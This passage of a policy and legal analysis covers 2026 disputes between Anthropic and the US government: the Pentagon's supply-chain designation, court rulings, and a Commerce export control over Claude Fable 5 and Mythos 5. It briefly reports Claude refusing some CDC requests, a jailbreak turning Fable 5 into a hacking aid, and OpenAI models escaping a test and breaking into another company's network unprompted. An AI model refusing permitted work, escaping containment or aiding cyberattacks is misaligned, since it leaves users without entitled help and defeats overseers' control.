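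Two incidents made the fear more concrete. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other incident concerned the US military's capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's part in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

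Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a company is free to criticize the government and turn down its business, but if it supplies something the military cannot operate without and keeps control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure what they will have when they need it. This argument for the Pentagon doesn't depend on Anthropic meaning any harm. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that the military needed full access to Anthropic's technology if that technology was going to be part of sensitive systems.

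Anthropic gave practical as well as moral reasons for its two limits. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law offered little protection. Claude might also gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic said it had never objected to particular military operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. After the designation, the company said the government was punishing it for its views.

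Anthropic also denied that it could do what Michael feared. It said that once it had supplied a copy of the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not change that copy, shut it down or see what users typed into it. To provide an update, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving it. The government produced no evidence against any of this, and by the summer it had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might slip something harmful into the next version.

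The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for better versions of Claude. If Anthropic had shut down, the Pentagon would still have had a working model, whereas Musk could cut Brazilians off from X in an afternoon. But AI advances so fast that an old version loses much of its value within a year. Anthropic therefore had leverage, but it took effect slowly, which gave the Pentagon time to find another developer.

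Hegseth's two threats of February 24 seem compatible, although Lin thought they contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The more the military relied on Claude, the more reason it had to fear losing it and to worry about any limit on its use. But that fear does not explain why Hegseth told defense contractors to stop buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military, or why Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract on March 4, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here."

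### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth's two legal grounds sound alike but define the risk differently, and each led to a different court.

| | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
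| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25, 2026) |

On March 26, Lin provisionally blocked the government's use of the 2010 law and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. In August she ruled all three measures illegal. She held that Anthropic was not an adversary under the law, which is aimed at covert sabotage, because it had argued openly about a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised no security concern. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after newspapers had reported the dispute, and Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner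 through the press".

Lin's ruling took away the Pentagon's power to damage Anthropic's other business, which was worth far more than the contract. It did not give Anthropic the contract terms it wanted, and Lin wrote repeatedly that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value of $200 million. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and law firms were advising defense contractors to reconsider their ties with the company.

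Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity would have ruined Anthropic's fallback, much as Brazil's freeze on Starlink's accounts made defiance more expensive for Musk. But a court ordered the freeze, while Hegseth's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed his ban. Lin issued her provisional order less than four weeks after the ban. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that the company had suffered no real harm. Lin gave the figures little weight because they came from months when her order was protecting the company.

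The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law, which bars a supplier from an agency's systems and from contractors' work for that agency. On April 8 the court declined to pause the exclusion while it heard the case. The Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

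The final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude to follow a set of principles and refuse some tasks. Those refusals had stopped government users more than once. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how the majority applied the statute to this conduct. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so a supplier's conduct can make it a risk even without a bad motive. The court said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

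Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch but thought this made little difference, because the Pentagon would want new versions and Anthropic would shape each one in training. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He seems right that the Pentagon's dependence lay in its need for new versions. A new version would not necessarily be dangerous, since the Pentagon could test it and refuse to install it. But refusing would leave the military with an aging model, which gives Anthropic some leverage over the Pentagon.

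Katsas found no retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. He and Lin were judging different measures, and his court said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower 2010 law. Their views on motive are harder to reconcile, since both measures date from March 3 and rest on Michael's memo. Perhaps each is right about a different part of the dispute. A supplier that quietly refused the clause would probably have lost its place in Pentagon systems too, but it is hard to believe that Hegseth would have told the whole defense industry to shun it.

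Claiming urgency, the Pentagon had also skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires. Anthropic (2026) said in its court brief that it received the determination itself only on March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic then had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned the company down on June 3.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list with sabotage and malicious functions, should mean something similarly underhanded, and Anthropic had been open about its limits. She also said that under the majority's reading, the next supplier could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This part of the case matters most for other developers. A supplier usually gains leverage when its customer can't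 easily get around its conditions, but under the majority's reading, the ability to enforce those conditions is itself a legal reason to exclude the supplier.

The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Its petition accuses the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for turning to a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive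 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the executive's favor, which is a short record to predict from.

### Replacing Claude

Within hours of the break on February 27, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff that leaked soon afterward, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". Whatever the safeguards' merit, the Pentagon had found that same day another leading developer whose terms it could accept.

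Civilian agencies also moved quickly. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform immediately, and the federal personnel office blocked access the same day. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's commercial partners replaced Claude with a rival model to keep a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth was right that he had other vendors for this kind of work.

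The Pentagon was much slower. It announced in October that it had stopped using Claude, about a month after its own deadline and more than seven months after Trump's order. Testing is probably part of the reason. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably had to pass similar checks. Contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the military. Several of their trade associations told Lin's court that members would have to re-engineer these products to keep their contracts.

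Lin's March order may have slowed the removal a little, but it expressly let the Pentagon move to other providers, and the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force. The delay is therefore a reasonable rough measure of how much the Pentagon relied on Claude. Seven months is a long time to keep a supplier that the Pentagon had called a threat to national security, though much less than the two years it had taken to build the relationship.

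The Pentagon needed Anthropic's cooperation during the changeover. Hegseth ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it was odd to demand Claude for six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

Anthropic had little leverage to demand better terms during those months, because it could not switch off the copies the military already had. It could have withheld support or new versions, but doing that in wartime would have proved Michael's point and probably lost the company the sympathy of the courts. Amodei's standing offer to help with the handover gave up a threat he could hardly have carried out. The offer also helped the company later, when Lin cited it in finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements and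 not for how it negotiated.

### The government wants Mythos

On April 7, 2026, a day before the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model the government could not get elsewhere. The company considered the model too good at hacking for general release, so it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

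Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it made Mythos available outside the company. It later gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies begin using Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had started to deploy it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, is part of the Defense Department, and the rest of the department was under orders to remove Anthropic's models.

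In April, two months after Hegseth had tried to scare away many of Anthropic's customers, the White House opposed the company's plan to let more organizations use Mythos. It partly feared that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve the government well. No government has had this worry about a social network, which becomes more useful as people join. A large AI model runs on a limited number of chips, and every new customer uses some of their capacity, so the government was competing with Anthropic's other customers for Mythos.

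In the same spring, the government expelled Anthropic's Claude, which it could replace, and sought out the company's Mythos, which it could not. The contrast suggests that scarcity mattered, but the two cases also differed in other ways. Repairing software involves neither autonomous weapons nor the surveillance of Americans, so officials could use Mythos without reopening the quarrel. The officials were also different, since the budget office and NASA had never been party to Hegseth's negotiations. And from March 26, Lin's order stopped civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, which made it easier for them to deal with Anthropic again.

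The cooperation did not resolve other disputes. On June 3, two months after the Mythos announcement, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. That same month, the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models for 18 days. Officials who wanted Mythos were evidently unable or unwilling to make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms for Claude.

Mythos was also unlikely to remain unique for long. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated from public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. If the seven-month estimate is right, rivals improving at the usual pace would have caught up by about November, which is less time than a court case takes.

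Events in December fit that estimate. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, the two companies disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, did not name the algorithms and kept the methods secret. They saw no immediate danger to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery, and that on December 2 the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

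In this case the government depended on AI developers for a warning. If either company had sold or published the discovery, officials might have had no time to prepare. The companies publicly asked for nothing in return, and once they had told the government what they knew, they could no longer use that information to bargain. Officials still have a reason to keep talking to any company that might make another discovery like this one. But because OpenAI had found weaknesses too, that reason no longer applied only to Anthropic.

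### What dependence was worth

The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic's model gave the company time, because the Pentagon could not carry out its own order for more than seven months. As late as the summer, the government told Lin's court that it had not terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. But the Pentagon made better use of those months than Anthropic did, since each replacement that passed its tests left it with less to lose from the break. Anthropic's position was therefore strongest in late February, before the replacement had begun, and even then it could not get a contract that included its two limits.

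Anthropic's dealings with the government over Mythos show that dependence can also win a developer exceptions. The company gained supporters in the administration and a place on some government networks through these dealings, without having to drop either limit. Those gains may prove more valuable than the contract it lost. They did not improve its terms with the Pentagon, however, and Vincent found the two sides still at an impasse over the limits in late October.

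Judging by the platform cases, Anthropic should have fared better, because the state itself was using its product. Competition seems to be one reason it didn't. Ending the Pentagon's reliance on Claude was expensive but possible, because rivals of similar quality were willing to accept the "any lawful use" clause. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting them and doing without the best models. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers took the work.

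The second was that Hegseth cared more about the precedent than about the contract. He had told his department to put the same clause in every AI contract, and publicly exempting one company would have undone that policy. Apple resisted the FBI over a single phone for much the same reason. A government that thinks this way will accept seven months of disruption rather than make a concession that every later supplier would cite.

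The Pentagon did not get its terms either, because Anthropic never agreed to unrestricted use. Anthropic was able to refuse because its commercial business survived, which was due more to Lin's court than to the military's need for Claude. If the ban on all commercial activity had stayed in force, the company would have had to weigh its two limits against billions of dollars in revenue, and it might have decided differently.

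## Can a government switch off a model by calling access to it an export?

In June 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The department used an export control, a rule that requires a government license to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. The models stayed on servers, and customers used them over the internet. Lawyers doubt that such use is an export, and no court has decided the question. Anthropic still switched the models off within hours of the order, and by the time it got them back 18 days later, it had promised the government early access to future ones.

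### Eighteen days in June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a move. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The same section says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, Trump's adviser David Sacks had secured the voluntary approach because he thinks licensing would end up benefiting the largest AI companies.

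Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers scan Fable 5's conversations for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and pass those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

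At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The term includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

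Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out of both that night. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

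### How serious was the jailbreak?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way past the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm this when a House committee asked him in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks.

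Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5, and they turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. An unnamed official gave Axios a somewhat different reason: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. If that was the aim, no repair to Fable 5 would have been enough.

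Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the flaws the model had found were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

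Anthropic kept to this view after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also showed how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claims are specific, and Amazon and the Commerce Department had the report and could have checked them. Anthropic adds that researchers at the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

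Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might use to decide whether to apply export controls to a model. It can ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Or it can control any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market, on the ground that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Anthropic's defense, even if correct, works only under the first test. Hoefer notes that officials may drift toward the second because it is easier to apply, since it doesn't require them to know what every other model can do.

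The government's behavior fits neither test well. If the ability alone was the problem, the government should have restricted GPT-5.5, but it did not. It also cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models. Semafor reported that they were worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry would explain why the letter covered Mythos when Amazon's report was about Fable. But the evidence for it is thin. Hoefer found that an earlier report of a China-linked group gaining access came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

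Some people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who had excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's systems, publicly celebrated it, and the administration reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The administration's pressure on OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a grudge.

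### The law, step by step

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, its Bureau of Industry and Security lists an item, and anyone exporting it to certain places then needs a license. Adding an item can take months of public rulemaking.

The bureau can avoid the delay by sending an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they often came before broader public rules. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review applications for export licenses, do not have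 to approve such a letter. Lutnick sent his without interagency review.

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the bureau require a license where an item might end up serving military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks this worry had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the firm could find no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner in every country (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick did not explain why a risk from Chinese intelligence officers justified cutting off a Canadian programmer in Toronto.

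The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also sets out a process of interagency review and public notice for identifying those technologies, and the department does not seem to have followed it. Courts have also not decided whether it had to do so for an interim control on one company.

Both provisions apply only if something is exported, but the law defines exports more broadly than most people would. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. The rule was written for things like blueprints and code, where it is clear what the engineer has received. With an AI model, the government could mean three different things by an export.

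| What the government controls | What counts as the export | Who is affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Sending a copy abroad, or giving a foreign employee access to one | Foreign staff and anyone who would receive a copy | Customers never receive the weights |
| Outputs | Giving a foreigner an answer that contains controlled technical information | Foreigners who ask for such answers | The letter named models, not kinds of answers |
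| Remote use | Letting a foreigner send the model any request at all | Every foreign customer | The department had long treated remote use of software as no export |

Export controls on a model's weights are the easiest to defend, because the weights are the technology itself. The Biden administration put the weights of some models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. Ordinary users of Fable 5 never had access to its weights, so controlling the weights would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers and not those users. Rozenshtein points out that some of these researchers might have been needed to fix the fault.

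Export controls on a model's outputs could apply to its customers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If tools for breaking into computers are controlled items, Rozenshtein argues, an answer that helps someone build one may itself be controlled technology. This argument avoids the problem that customers never see the weights, because they do see the answers. But it covers only dangerous answers. To ban a foreigner from using Fable 5 even for harmless tasks such as planning a holiday, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

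The department therefore had to treat remote use as an export in order to shut out every foreign customer. This is the weakest of the three claims. Mayer Brown lists three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised companies that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, suggesting that the law did not already cover it.

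Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply the department could make. A foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model's abilities, giving access may be much like giving away the technology. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because the regulations already cover a similar case. Programmers write software as source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code. Yet giving object code to a foreigner in the US is not a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

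The essay also mentions an exception for software that has already been widely distributed. This exception seems a poor defense for Anthropic, which had spent three days selling access to Fable 5 but had never given customers a copy.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" and the *Harvard Law Review* essay called it "novel and uncertain", but they disagree less than those words suggest. Rozenshtein was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use was an export. Once the letter was public, his argument from outputs became harder to use, because Lutnick had not mentioned any kind of output or any controlled item the models might help someone make. The government still had a sound claim over the weights, but customers never had those, and its claim over the remote use they lost was doubtful. A judge might still have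 hesitated to overrule the department on a question of national security.

### A lawsuit that ended too soon

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks what evidence the department had of a military-intelligence risk, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. The members wanted answers by June 26, the day Lutnick partly relented.

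The legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for managing legal cases. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed programmers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes Legion's main argument, that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. Legion also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government control.

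No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that an agency had shut off a commercial service "without warning, without evidence, and without process", and that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

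The FBI's case against Apple ended in much the same way, with the government withdrawing before a higher court could rule on its powers. Such endings can benefit officials, because a ruling against them would make the power useless as a threat. An untested power can still frighten a company, particularly one that would lose a great deal while waiting for a ruling. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had a strong case and a judge who moved quickly, but it still took nearly four weeks after Hegseth's ban to win a provisional order. It resumed business sooner when it negotiated over Fable 5.

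### What Anthropic agreed to

The talks took place almost daily. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other officials while Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction. Lutnick addressed the June 26 letter to Brown. The letter records that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

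The letter of June 30 went further. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw it for Reuters, report that Anthropic agreed to work on protocols for future models as well and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic set out its own, more detailed list of commitments that day:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's own technical staff will help.
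- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send officials its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will create teams to work on the government's research priorities and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with officials and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

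Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is Hoefer's test of added risk, so if the government adopts the scale, it will have accepted part of the argument Anthropic lost on June 12.

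Much of this was not new. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and already had an agreement with CAISI. The computing power was probably the most expensive addition, and Anthropic did not say how much it would provide.

The biggest change was in the penalty for ending cooperation with the testers. Before June, Anthropic would have lost some goodwill, but now it might lose its best model, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments".

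### Who gained

The government got early access, information and computing power without having to defend its reading of the law. It also gained some control over OpenAI, to which it had sent no letter. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. The administration had only asked, and agencies were still designing the voluntary framework that the June 2 order called for, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models in an evening. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he told Congress that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June 2 order.

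The shutdown hurt the government too. The NSA lost access to the latest version of Mythos, which it had been using, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Companies that were using it to find weaknesses in their own software also lost access. Allied governments complained about depending on decisions in Washington. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed by five senators in August, warns that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available will plan around it, perhaps by using a Chinese one. The senators note that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order. That rise may have had other causes, but the worry is sensible, because a business that has seen its model disappear on a Friday evening has good reason to keep a second supplier.

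These losses would have grown the longer the models were off, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. Anthropic, whose latest valuation was more than $900 billion, also had reason to settle. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and investors would not have liked a long ban on its best product.

As with ChatGPT in Italy, the quick settlement doesn't show how much the government could have obtained if it had pushed harder, because the terms were probably easy for the company to meet. But the US government was keeping the two models from every customer in the world, so it could have asked for terms that no Italian regulator would ever get. It probably kept its demands modest because of its own losses and the risk that an outrageous demand would send Anthropic to court.

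### The reach of a home state

In the platform disputes, a government could block a service only at home. When Brazil suspended X, the company kept earning money everywhere else, and Brazilians could still reach it with a VPN. After Lutnick's letter, Anthropic stopped running Fable 5 for the public, so Brazilians, Italians and Americans all lost access at the same moment, and a VPN could not restore it. Brazil's court had needed internet providers and app stores to carry out its block. The US government needed only Anthropic to obey, and the company's leaders, offices and bank accounts were all in the US.

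A foreign government can threaten only a developer's sales in its own market, so the developer can fall back on its sales elsewhere. The US, as the home state, can threaten all of the developer's sales. Apple also faced its home government in 2016, but the FBI wanted it to write new software, and it is harder to force a company to make something than to make it stop. An order to stop also requires nothing from the company's engineers except switching the service off.

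The total shutdown was partly an unintended result of export law, which applies to nationality as well as location. A company can easily see roughly where a user is connecting from, which is how OpenAI blocked Italy in 2023, but a French student in Boston has the same sort of internet address as her American roommate. Because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart, an order about foreigners also cut off American companies and the NSA, which made it much more painful for the government that issued it.

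If Anthropic had verified its customers' nationality, the government could have let Americans keep their access and left the restriction in place for longer. Developers may well face pressure to add such checks, and there are good security reasons for some of them, but each one would make the next export control easier to impose. The list attached to the June 26 letter was a first step in this direction. It restored access to Mythos 5 for organizations the government wanted to have it, including their foreign employees, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

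### From a letter to a law

The executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic needed a license. This was legally consistent because the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models and doesn't limit the Commerce Department's other powers, though developers could easily miss the distinction. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the administration's approach as volatile and as undercutting efforts to govern AI internationally.

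Even people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model disliked this method. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block models that outside testers find unacceptably risky, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The five senators also asked for a law. In one of their nine questions, they asked what legal authority officials had to request changes to a model informally while mentioning that an export control might follow, and how such requests were recorded.

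Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler presented the June controls as a step toward objective standards for reviewing all frontier models. Congress began to consider its own bills, especially after July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's network without being told to. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would give developers a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The same month, Republican senators stopped attempts to rush two AI safety bills through. Executives of the leading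 AI companies instead signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

By early December there were three serious proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the bill would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

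A law like this would strengthen the government's threat because officials could stop a model for Americans and foreigners alike on the ground that it was dangerous, without having to pretend that a customer typing a question is an export. A company could not hope that a court would throw out the government's whole case. But if the law also set standards and allowed appeals, officials would find it harder to hold back a model to extract something unrelated, such as computing power for government research. A developer with a safe model and poor relations with the White House would probably be better off than Anthropic was in June.

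Anthropic has since circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. How far that is true depends on how much power the government already has, and Legion's suit ended before a judge could rule on that.

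## How much power do export-controlled chips give a state over a developer?

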